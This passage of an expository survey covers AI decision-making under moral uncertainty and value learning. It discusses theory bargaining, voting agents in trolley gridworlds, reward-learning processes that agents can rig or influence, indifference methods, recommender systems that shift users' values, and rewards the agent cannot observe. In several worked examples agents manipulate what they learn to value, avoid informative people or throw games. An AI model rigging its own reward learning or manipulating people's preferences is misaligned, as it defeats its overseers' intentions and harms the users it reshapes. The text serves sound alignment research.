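Another response is to let the theories negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a proposal by Nick Bostrom and others that treats the theories as delegates to a parliament, who decide by some combination of bargaining and voting. Under John Nash's model of bargaining, which is standard in economics, this could remove the problem of scale. The model selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the delegates' gains, where a gain is the improvement on what a delegate gets if the talks fail. Raising each gain to the power of that delegate's weight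 allows the delegates to have unequal influence.

Suppose the budget agent can spend a fraction $x$ of its money on the first programme, with benefits in proportion, and each delegate measures its gains from the split it likes least. The agent then maximises

$$(40x)^{0.6}\,(30(1-x))^{0.4},$$

which is largest at $x=0.6$. Multiplying the second view's scores by ten only multiplies the whole product by a constant, so the best split stays the same.

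But the result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If neither programme would then get any money, and that outcome scores 0 on both views, the same method puts the entire budget into the first programme. When a firm and a union negotiate, failure can lead to a strike or a lockout, and each side can find out what that would cost. There is no equivalent outcome for moral theories, so the designer has to make up what happens when they fail to agree.

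### Starting from decisions under moral uncertainty

Riedener starts with a ranking of options under moral uncertainty and derives comparisons between theories from it, rather than finding the comparisons first and using them to rank options. Riedener applies this approach to *axiologies*, theories about which outcomes are better than others, and mostly leaves other kinds of moral theory aside.

The ranking covers *prospects*, each of which gives a probability to every pair of a theory and an outcome. Riedener assumes that each theory's own ranking and the overall ranking of prospects all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. A further condition links the theories' rankings to the overall ranking when two prospects have the same credences in the theories. If every theory with a positive credence rates the two prospects equally good, they are equally good overall. If none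 of these theories rates the first prospect lower and at least one rates it higher, the first is better overall.

Riedener proves from these assumptions that a function $u(i,x)$ exists that assigns a number to outcome $x$ under theory $i$, and whose expected value reproduces both the overall ranking and the ranking of each theory. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which all the theories share. Riedener then defines a comparison between theories as a comparison between values of this function.

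For the budget agent, this works much like the holiday lottery that fixed the utility of Bangkok, with credences in place of the odds. We lower the agent's credence in the second view until the two programmes seem equally good overall. Suppose this happens at 0.2. The first programme is better by 40 points on the first view, so the second programme must be better by 160 points on the second view, because 0.8 × 40 = 0.2 × 160. At the agent's actual credence of 0.4, the second programme is better overall, because 0.4 × 160 = 64 is greater than 0.6 × 40 = 24.

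The argument has a precedent in John Harsanyi's 1955 work, which used similar conditions to derive a social ranking from individuals' preferences. It also requires the ranking to cover some odd options. One is a button that a demon who knows the true theory has set up to help an animal if one theory is true and a human if another is. Riedener replies that such a button is conceivable, so a complete account ought to cover it. A theory with an absolute ban on lying doesn't fit at all, because it violates Continuity. If any chance of a lie is worse than none, no lottery that might lead to a lie is as good as an honest outcome.

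A more practical problem for a designer is that the theorem permits agents that compare the theories differently. Another agent could satisfy every condition and find the programmes equally good at a credence of 0.5, which would make the difference on the second view 40 points instead of 160. Riedener has explained what a comparison between theories could mean, but someone still has to judge at least one case of moral doubt before the method has any implications for the others.

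The philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed handling moral uncertainty without moral theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, describes Carr's strategy as maximising expected value using credences in narrower moral hypotheses, none of which amounts to a theory. Carr argued that an agent without theories has no need to compare them. Aboodi replies that the difficulty is justifying comparisons of value, whether or not they are between theories, though he thinks Carr's method can be put into practice.

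A small calculation supports the first part of this reply. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses: that a fish's pain is as bad as a human's, and that it is 1% as bad. If human pain counts as 1 under both hypotheses, the expected badness of fish pain is 0.505, about half that of human pain. If fish pain counts as 1 under both, the expected badness of human pain is 50.5, so fish pain is only about 2% as bad. The agent's credences are the same in both cases, but it still has to decide what to hold fixed across the hypotheses, which is the old problem of scale.

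### Trolleys on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) introduced some of the first learning agents that act under moral uncertainty. Each moral theory has its own reward function, and the agent has to find one policy that takes all of them into account. If the rewards were on a common scale, the agent could simply maximize their average, weighted by its credence in each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted a method for theories that don't share a scale. Their principle was that a theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it and not on the size of its rewards.

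One of the two methods they tried is *Nash voting*, in which a separate learner represents each theory. Each learner starts with the same budget of votes and at each step uses some of them for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each learner tries to get the highest return by its own theory's standards, so it can vote tactically.

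*Variance voting* removes the tactics by computing the votes directly. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return according to theory $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its compromise policy. The agent chooses the action that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the credence, $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i$ over the actions in that state, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $Q_i$ across actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters.

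The test worlds were small grids with a runaway trolley. In the basic version, the trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent reaches a switch and diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the *deontological* theory (one that judges acts by rules) counts only the harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the credence in utilitarianism that the agent needed to pull the switch did not depend on $X$, although one would expect it to fall as $X$ grows. Both learners used their whole voting budgets on the single decision, so the theory with more credence always won. When each episode contained two trolley problems, the learners sometimes saved votes for a second problem with higher stakes, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to $X$. Under variance voting, the agent was sensitive to $X$ even in the basic version.

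A second world added the option of pushing a large man in front of the trolley. The scores were:

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley towards 2 people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but it is close to the best option under both. Under Nash voting, the agent never diverted it, apart from minor glitches, because whichever learner had the majority could impose its favourite. When Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the learners without telling them which theory they would face, tactical voting became harder and the agent sometimes compromised. Under variance voting, the agent compromised whenever the credences were fairly close, because diverting then had the highest average normalised score. For one decision with ten people on the track and equal credences, the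 averages are about 0.49 for diverting, −0.27 for pushing and −0.21 for doing nothing.

Variance voting failed a different test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the basic problem, with a score of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory would recommend this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many situations where it had previously pulled the switch. For example, suppose five people are on the track and the scores are normalised over that decision alone. Without the doomsday action, the agent pulls the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With it, the threshold rises to about 0.89, because the large penalty stretches the utilitarian scale, so the difference between one death and five counts for much less after normalisation.

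One could delete the doomsday action, since both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. They also had reason to expect some flaw in their voting systems, because Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it always respects unanimous preferences and never lets an irrelevant option change the result. Variance voting respects unanimity, but the doomsday action changes its result. Nash voting was unaffected by the doomsday action, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspected, without proof, that it can violate unanimity.

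The credences in these experiments were fixed. A designer could change them without retraining the agent, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained the learners for many different credences at once. But the agent could learn nothing about which theory was right, so it had no reason to investigate, like the agent with the sealed coin.

### Credences that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let the weights vary with the circumstances. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and another contains an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with the fire in only one room.

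The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological rule to help people in immediate danger. The utilitarian case for the insulin depends on a forecast about the blockade, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to make a good one. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room and give all other judgements a reliability of 1. One of their rules takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability for each theory, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For the left room this gives 0.1 and 0.4, which become 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. For the right room the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

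Utilitarianism scores the left room at 1 and the right room at 0, while the deontological rule scores them at 0 and 3. The expected values are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the left room and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. It would have made the same choice without any adjustment, since the original credences give expected values of 0.6 and 1.2.

In a second example, the decision does change. The robot is now unsure between two forms of utilitarianism. One scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the other scores them 4 and 3. The second form uses a simple, reliable rule to judge the right room, which raises the robot's credence in that form to about 0.87 when it evaluates that room. The expected values are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right even though both theories favour the left room.

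Szabo and Modgil defend this result by comparing it with *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six largest departments. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the robot chose well. If 3 is subtracted from both of the second theory's scores, they become 1 and 0. The left room still scores higher under that theory by the same amount, but the expected values are now 1 and 0, so the robot goes left. Once the weights differ between options, the decision depends on where zero falls on each theory's scale, and most theories have no natural zero.

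The robot's doubt about the blockade is also a doubt about facts, so the robot could lower the expected number of diabetics saved without changing its credence in utilitarianism. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents ought to adjust their credences by these rules.

### Refusing to rank everything

All of these methods end with a complete ranking of the options. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have one. The argument comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that several attractive principles in this field can't all be true. In the simplest of the theorems that Eckersley uses, they lead round in a circle:

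1. Start with a population of very happy people, all equally well off. Making them slightly happier and adding people with lives barely worth living does not make things worse.
2. If enough people join, it is at least as good to give everyone an equal life only slightly better than those of the newcomers.
3. Making everyone in this large, equal population a little happier is an improvement, even if their lives are still barely worth living.
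4. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

If the population in step 1 is the one that step 4 describes, the large population is better than the happy one, and the happy one is at least as good as the large one. So no consistent ranking can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley argues that learning values from people doesn't solve this, because their judgements about pairs of outcomes will contain the same cycle.

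Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. In one version, the agent can treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two steps in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the other three would determine it by transitivity. Another version assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one step, so the steps' probabilities of failing must add up to at least 1. In a circle of $n$ steps, at least one step therefore fails with probability $1/n$ or more, which is 1/4 here.

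An agent that can't rank its options still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a clear margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If the agent instead gave each ranking numerical utilities and averaged them, it would have a complete ranking again and would be certain to violate one of the four principles.

The same point creates a difficulty for two conjectures at the end of Eckersley's paper. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. But the agent with the sealed coin is uncertain about its objective and behaves exactly like an agent that is certain its objective is the average of the possible objectives. So if the first conjecture is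 true, the second can't hold for every agent with an uncertain objective. The second conjecture would need to specify how the agent responds to its uncertainty, for example by asking for help.

### Uncertainty about the rules for uncertainty

An agent could also be unsure which of these methods is right. If the second view's scores are multiplied by ten, the budget agent funds the second programme under averaging but the first under variance normalisation. If the agent needs a further rule to choose between the methods, it may be unsure about that rule too, and so on without end.

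Riedener replies that people can follow a norm without being certain of it. Someone who believes the best daily protein intake is 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight can still plan a meal, even while suspecting that the true figure is 0.7 or 0.9. Riedener therefore treats thinking about how to handle moral uncertainty as a way of making better decisions, much like gathering evidence, and cites I. J. Good's proof that free evidence is worth having. Riedener admits that the proof doesn't quite fit, because Good assumed that the agent will go on to maximise expected value, and reflection might convince the agent that it shouldn't. Riedener also argues that a critic's demand for a justification at every level would count against thinking about anything at all.

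That is a reasonable answer for a person, who can stop reflecting and rely on judgement. The budget agent has only the procedures its designer gave it. The designer could include several methods and a credence in each, but would also have to write the rule for combining them, and the agent would apply that rule even if it was wrong.

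## An agent that can influence what it learns to value

An agent that takes its moral view from a panel may gain by choosing which panel to consult. More generally, an agent that acts while still learning its goal can score well by pursuing the goal it ends up with, or by making sure it ends up with one that is easy to achieve.

Suppose an office robot has time to make ten cups of coffee or one cup of tea. Under its coffee goal, each cup of coffee is worth 1 and tea is worth nothing. Under its tea goal, each cup of tea is worth 1 and coffee is worth nothing. The robot starts with a credence of 1/2 in each goal and adopts the goal named by the first person it asks. It knows that Ann will say "coffee" and Ben will say "tea". If it asks Ann, it makes ten coffees and scores 10. If it asks Ben, it makes one tea and scores 1. If it asks nobody, it makes ten coffees for an expected score of 5. So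 it asks Ann, and would do so even if everyone in the office wanted tea.

The agent in the corridor had a better reason to ask its designer a question, because the designer already meant one of two things and the answer would reveal which. Ann's answer only changes the goal by which the robot will be scored, without giving the robot any new information.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this can happen. Their agent takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each one, which produces a complete history $h_n$. It has a prior $\xi$ over environments $\mu$, and chooses its actions by a policy $\pi$. A reward function $R$ scores a complete history, so its output is a return. A *learning process* $\rho$ is a rule that takes each complete history and gives a probability distribution over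 reward functions, $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n).$$

The problem is that $h_n$ appears twice in the inner sum, so the agent's actions affect both the history being scored and which $R$ is used to score it.

Let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average reward function after a history. The learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point $h_m$ in the history, the expected result of learning,

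$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n),$$

is the same for every policy. It is *uninfluenceable* if learning only reveals a fact about the environment. Formally, there must be a distribution $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, but the example of Ann and Ben also illustrates them. If the robot knows that Ann and Ben always agree, but doesn't know which drink they will name, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the robot knows that Ann will say "coffee" and Ben will say "tea", the process is riggable.

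In an intermediate case, Ann and Ben each independently say "coffee" or "tea" with probability 1/2. The process is then unriggable, since the robot expects an even mixture of the two goals whomever it asks, but it is still influenceable. In the world where Ann would say "coffee" and Ben would say "tea", their answers can't both reveal a fact about which goal is right, so the robot partly determines its goal by choosing whom to ask.

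Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that an agent can't expect to become more confident in a hypothesis by choosing what evidence to look at. The agent's credence may go up or down, but its expected later credence equals its present one. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments gives the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour.

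The converse is weaker than it sounds, because the construction relies on inventing a fact about which reward function is right in each world. When Ann and Ben answer independently, there are four worlds, one for each pair of answers. Where both would say "coffee", the right reward function becomes 1.5 times the coffee goal minus 0.5 times the tea goal, which penalizes tea even though nobody in the office wanted that. Where they disagree, it is an even mixture of the two goals. If Ann says "coffee", the reward functions in the two remaining worlds still average to exactly the coffee goal.

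An unriggable process can even reverse what the designer intended. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

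### What the agent will do to its own learning

Riggable processes lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose Ann works upstairs and the walk lowers the robot's score by 2 under either goal. Asking her now scores 8, still more than the 5 for making coffee without asking. But making the same ten coffees without the walk would score 10 under the coffee goal and 0 under the tea goal, while asking first scores 8 and −2. The robot accepts a lower score under both goals to "learn" something it already knows. If Ann and Ben would both say "tea", the robot avoids them, since asking would reduce its score from 5 to 1.

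Armstrong and colleagues found the same behaviour in trained agents. An agent in a grid of 12 squares could collect money, worth 10 under the banker goal, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor goal. Each turn reduced its score by 0.1. The father was one square away and the mother was two squares away in the other direction. A standard agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it asked. A second agent, described below, had the goal that the mother would name if asked. The researchers used this goal to calculate both agents' true scores.

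| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | True score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
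| They agree, but on either with equal probability | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The 2.45 in the third row depends on treating the mother as the authority. With the father as the authority, the standard agent would have scored 5.2. The first two rows are more informative, because in them the agent knows in advance what the mother will say and still asks her needlessly or avoids her.

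A theorem in the paper shows that a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions, keeping averages intact, so that the best policy at some point is certain to do worse than another policy under all of them. For example, suppose action $a$ makes the agent learn $R_1$, which scores $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 2, and action $b$ makes it learn $R_2$, which scores $a$ at −1 and $b$ at 0. The agent takes $a$ because that earns 1 under $R_1$, the function it will then have, while $b$ would earn 0 under $R_2$. But both functions score $b$ one point higher than $a$.

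### Asking what would have happened

The second agent in the grid used a *counterfactual* process, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change the instruction, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. To prevent this, the counterfactual process has the agent maximise whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

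A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a default policy and defining the right reward function in each environment as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. But the designer then has to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct their mistakes later therefore have to give up some protection against the agent's influence.

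### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong had described the problem earlier, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). In his example, an agent is evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death, and can make one cake or cause three deaths. If it judges its future actions by its present values, asking which is right is worth 1 and causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it judges them by the values it will have at the time, asking is worth 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it again doesn't ask.

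Armstrong proposes *conservation of expected ethics*, the condition that no action may change the agent's expected credence that a given utility function is correct. An agent that knows it will be told that cake is moral must therefore value cake already. This is not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. If someone is going to tell it that the harder option is the moral one, the agent will avoid hearing this, even though its credence in cake stays at 1/2 throughout. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, but admits that this may be too strong to be useful and that it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

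The paper's more practical proposal is to compensate the agent for a change of goal. When its utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, it receives

$$v-E(v\mid\text{change})+E(u\mid\text{no change}).$$

Suppose the office robot values tea and can switch to valuing coffee. Switching would raise its score from 1 to 10 without compensation. With compensation, it expects 10 − 10 + 1 = 1, the same score as if it kept valuing tea, so it gains nothing by switching. If it starts out valuing coffee, it expects 1 − 1 + 10 = 10 from switching to tea, the same as if it didn't switch, so it has no reason to resist.

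An indifferent agent disregards the values it will have later. While the robot values tea, it will throw away all the coffee for a slightly better cup of tea, even if it knows it will value coffee in a minute. Armstrong acknowledges this and mentions two other problems from a paper on corrigibility: the agent may not preserve the mechanism that updates its values, and it may build other agents that lack one.

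*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies several such methods to a robot that is meant to give wristbands only to adults at a concert and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. Because the robot is rewarded for serving drinks, it gives wristbands to everybody. One remedy is to reward it for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. This remedy needs a sensible default policy and gives people no control over what the robot does in the actual world. Another has a human check a random 1% of guests and bases the drinks reward only on them. The robot can't influence who gets checked, so it does best by judging everyone's age honestly. The paper also extends the compensation method, with the warning that an agent would lose nothing by deleting its compensation.

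### When people change their minds

For learning to be uninfluenceable, the agent must be learning about a fact it can't alter. If the agent is learning a person's values, that fact could be what the person wanted before the agent was switched on, or what they would have come to want without it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, tested these candidates and others in a model where the person's reward function is part of the environment's state. In one example, a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first such recommendation at −100, but afterwards he rates each one at 100. Over three steps the total is 100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in each:

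| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The system entrenches early mistakes |
| The one the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person improve on that course |
| The person's at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
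| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged evaluation | Someone has to choose it |
| Every evaluation the person could reach, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An agent cannot affect what a person wants at the start, or what they would have wanted without it. It could learn either one by an uninfluenceable process and still have a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate it once he became one. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he later rates each step at −10.

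Tying an assistant to a person's past values may have a cost even if the assistant isn't trying to change anyone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user who adapts to changing circumstances at rate $w$ while an assistant pulls the user, with strength $\alpha$, towards its own record of the user's values. The assistant updates that record at rate $\lambda$. If circumstances drift steadily at speed $v$, the user ends up behind them by

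$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

With the paper's default settings for $\lambda$ and $w$ (0.1 and 0.05), the lag is $20v$ without any pull, $40v$ at $\alpha=0.1$ and $120v$ at $\alpha=0.5$. The gap between user and assistant is $v/\lambda$ whatever the pull, so users can't detect the extra lag by checking whether the assistant still agrees with them. With faster updating ($\lambda=1$), the lag at $\alpha=0.1$ falls from $40v$ to $22v$. The direction of the result largely follows from the model's assumptions that circumstances determine which values work best and that the assistant can only pull backwards. The model is more useful for showing how the size of the lag depends on each rate.

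Recent experiments provide evidence that chatbots can change people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, as intended, and that the shifts persisted for 14 days. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns. Tomašev and colleagues also cite an experiment in which short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Many people would welcome that change and object to what happened to Bob, but the two could have the same mathematical structure. Carroll and colleagues note that, in their own examples, retelling the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

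So something outside the model has to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, counts a change of view as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the new view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents their own values. A change that follows from correcting a factual mistake is also acceptable. Many ordinary changes of mind would meet these criteria, but a thoroughly converted Bob might also feel that his new values were his own.

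Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that an AI system would often do nothing if its actions had to be acceptable under every possible evaluation. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and propose to limit it. A system would try to improve a person's well-being under several constraints. One is that the person, judging by their final preferences, must not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events. The influence on Bob would pass that test, since by the end he wants the conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and someone has to decide how strict those limits should be.

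## A reward the agent cannot see

The office robot always got an answer when it asked which drink to make, even if it had picked the person who answered, but a donor who pays for mosquito nets never learns whether the gift saved a child. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2019) worked out conditions under which an agent that cannot see its reward can still learn to act well. The conditions depend on whether the agent could find out what it is achieving, even if finding out takes a lot of resources and is rarely done.

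### Two buttons and a blank screen

In Kosoy's opening example, an agent has a red button and a blue button, and it cannot learn which is better because it observes the same thing in every state. It starts in a state worth 1/2. From then on, one button always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent knows what each state is worth but not which button leads where, and it has a credence of 1/2 in each possibility. No press does lasting damage, because the good button leads to the state worth 1 from every state.

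The agent's history contains only its own presses and identical screens. Both hypotheses give those screens a probability of 1, so the agent's credence never changes. If it presses red with probability $p$ on some step, its expected reward is $p$ if red is good and $1-p$ if blue is good. The average of the two is 1/2 for every $p$. An agent that knew the right button would get a reward of 1 on every step after the start.

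A reward $n$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The informed agent's return is $\tfrac12+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and the ignorant agent's expected return is $\tfrac12\cdot 1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ these are 9.5 and 5, so the regret is 4.5.

One might try to avoid the problem by replacing each unseen reward with its expected value given the agent's history. The agent can calculate this *perceived reward*, and the replacement leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, because averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average. An agent that maximises expected return would therefore make the same choices with either reward.

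The regret, however, differs. In the example the perceived reward is always 1/2, so the best possible return at $\gamma=0.9$ is 5, the agent gets 5, and its regret appears to be zero. The comparison agent knows which button is good, but its reward is still calculated as if it didn't. A designer who looked only at perceived rewards would conclude that the agent had nothing left to learn. Kosoy adds that the perceived reward depends on the whole history and may be much harder to compute with.

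### Defining value by what the agent could find out

The good and bad states in this example differ only in their value. Kosoy compares the agent to a donor who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing in the world. A donor who cares about people in Africa is in a better position, because someone can measure how those people are doing.

Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state gives the probabilities of the agent's future observations under every policy it might follow from now on. The definition is recursive in the number of steps left. With no steps left, there is nothing to predict, so there is only one state. With $n+1$ steps left, a state gives the probability of each observation after each action, and the $n$-step state that would follow. Two situations that lead to the same predictions under every policy are the same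 instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

A reward over instrumental states can depend on more than a utility function over percepts can. The donor could fly to the village and see whether the child lived, so the two outcomes are different instrumental states, and the reward can differ between them even if the donor never makes the trip. The reward also stays defined when the agent adopts a new theory of physics, because any model that predicts the agent's observations determines the instrumental states. In the corridor, two hypotheses that no observation could distinguish gave the middle place different values. Under Kosoy's definition the middle place has one value, although the definition doesn't determine what that value is.

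Kosoy also requires the reward to be *affine*, which means that the value of a probabilistic mixture of states is the weighted average of their values. Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes, and opening either destroys the other. Each box holds a ball or nothing. An even chance of "both full" or "both empty" gives the agent a 1/2 chance of finding a ball whichever box it opens. So does an even chance of "only the left full" or "only the right full". No experiment can distinguish these two mixtures, so they must have the same value:

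$$R(\text{both})+R(\text{neither})=R(\text{left})+R(\text{right}).$$

An agent that values the number of balls passes this test because 2 + 0 = 1 + 1, but one that gets a reward of 1 when the boxes match and 0 otherwise fails because 1 + 1 is not 0 + 0. Kosoy defends the condition by arguing that a mixture of states is indistinguishable from a lottery over them, and that under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the value of a lottery is already the average value of its outcomes.

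The remaining condition is that the reward is *continuous*, meaning that if two states lead to the same predictions for long enough, their rewards must be almost equal. This excludes a reward of 1 for a lamp that would burn forever and 0 for any other lamp. The longer a lamp burns before going out, the harder it is to tell from one that never does, but its reward would stay at 0 instead of approaching 1.

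### Every such reward has an experiment

Kosoy proved that these two conditions amount to the existence of a suitable experiment. An experiment consists of a policy $\pi$ that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a rule $r$ that gives a score to whatever the agent has observed by then. If $\mu$ is the instrumental state when the experiment begins and $h$ is the resulting history, the theorem connects rewards to experiments by

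$$R(\mu)=E_{h\sim\mu\pi}[\,r(h)\,].$$

Any bounded scoring rule gives a continuous and affine $R$. Conversely, for any continuous and affine $R$ with values between 0 and 1, some experiment with scores between −2 and 2 has exactly $R$ as its average score.

For the first half, mixing two environments mixes the probabilities of their histories, so it also mixes the average scores, which makes $R$ affine. Kosoy then shows that the chance of the experiment lasting more than $n$ steps shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for all environments at once. Late events therefore barely affect the average score, so $R$ is continuous.

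The boxes illustrate the other half. Suppose a ball in the left box is worth 0.75 and a ball in the right box is worth 0.25. The agent opens the left box with probability 3/4 and the right with probability 1/4, and scores 1 if it finds a ball. Its average score equals the total value of the balls, even though it opens only one box. In the general proof, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with that action's result.

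For rewards that depend on longer futures, Kosoy uses continuity to approximate $R$ by functions of the first few steps. $R$ is then a rough approximation plus a series of corrections. The experiment measures one randomly chosen term and scales up the score to make up for the others.

The estimate is *unbiased*, which means only that it is right on average. If just the left box holds a ball, the state is worth 0.75, but any single experiment gives 1 or 0. The estimate also applies to the state at the start of the experiment, and the experiment may ruin that state.

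Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical arms and a few mice that run around and disrupt things. Levers on the outside control the arms, and sounds from inside hint at what is happening. Clippy can open a shutter to look at the metal, but it can't control the arms while the shutter is open, and opening it makes them thrash about and destroy whatever they have made. Clippy must therefore keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips, but it must sometimes open it and lose a batch to learn which levers make them.

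### What looking costs

An agent can have the same problem even when it can observe everything around it. Kosoy describes a robot that sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. The robot can see each ball's colour and which bin it is in, but it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier. It can find out by experimenting with a ball.

Suppose the robot has time to sort 1,000 balls, gets a reward of 1 for each ball it puts in the right bin, and can compare the weights of the two metals in the time it takes to sort ten balls. If it starts with a credence of 1/2 in each answer and never weighs anything, it expects to get 500. If it weighs first, it gets 990. If it had no way to weigh the metals, it would be in the same situation as in the two-button example.

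Kosoy's regret theorem covers cases like the robot's, in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know what it means physically. Kosoy left cases like Clippy's box, where the state itself is hidden, for later. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, an experiment with a bounded expected length, and no *traps*, meaning mistakes whose losses keep growing the further ahead the agent looks.

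The agent in the theorem draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. It then runs the experiment, updates and draws again. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, its average regret per step is at most a constant times

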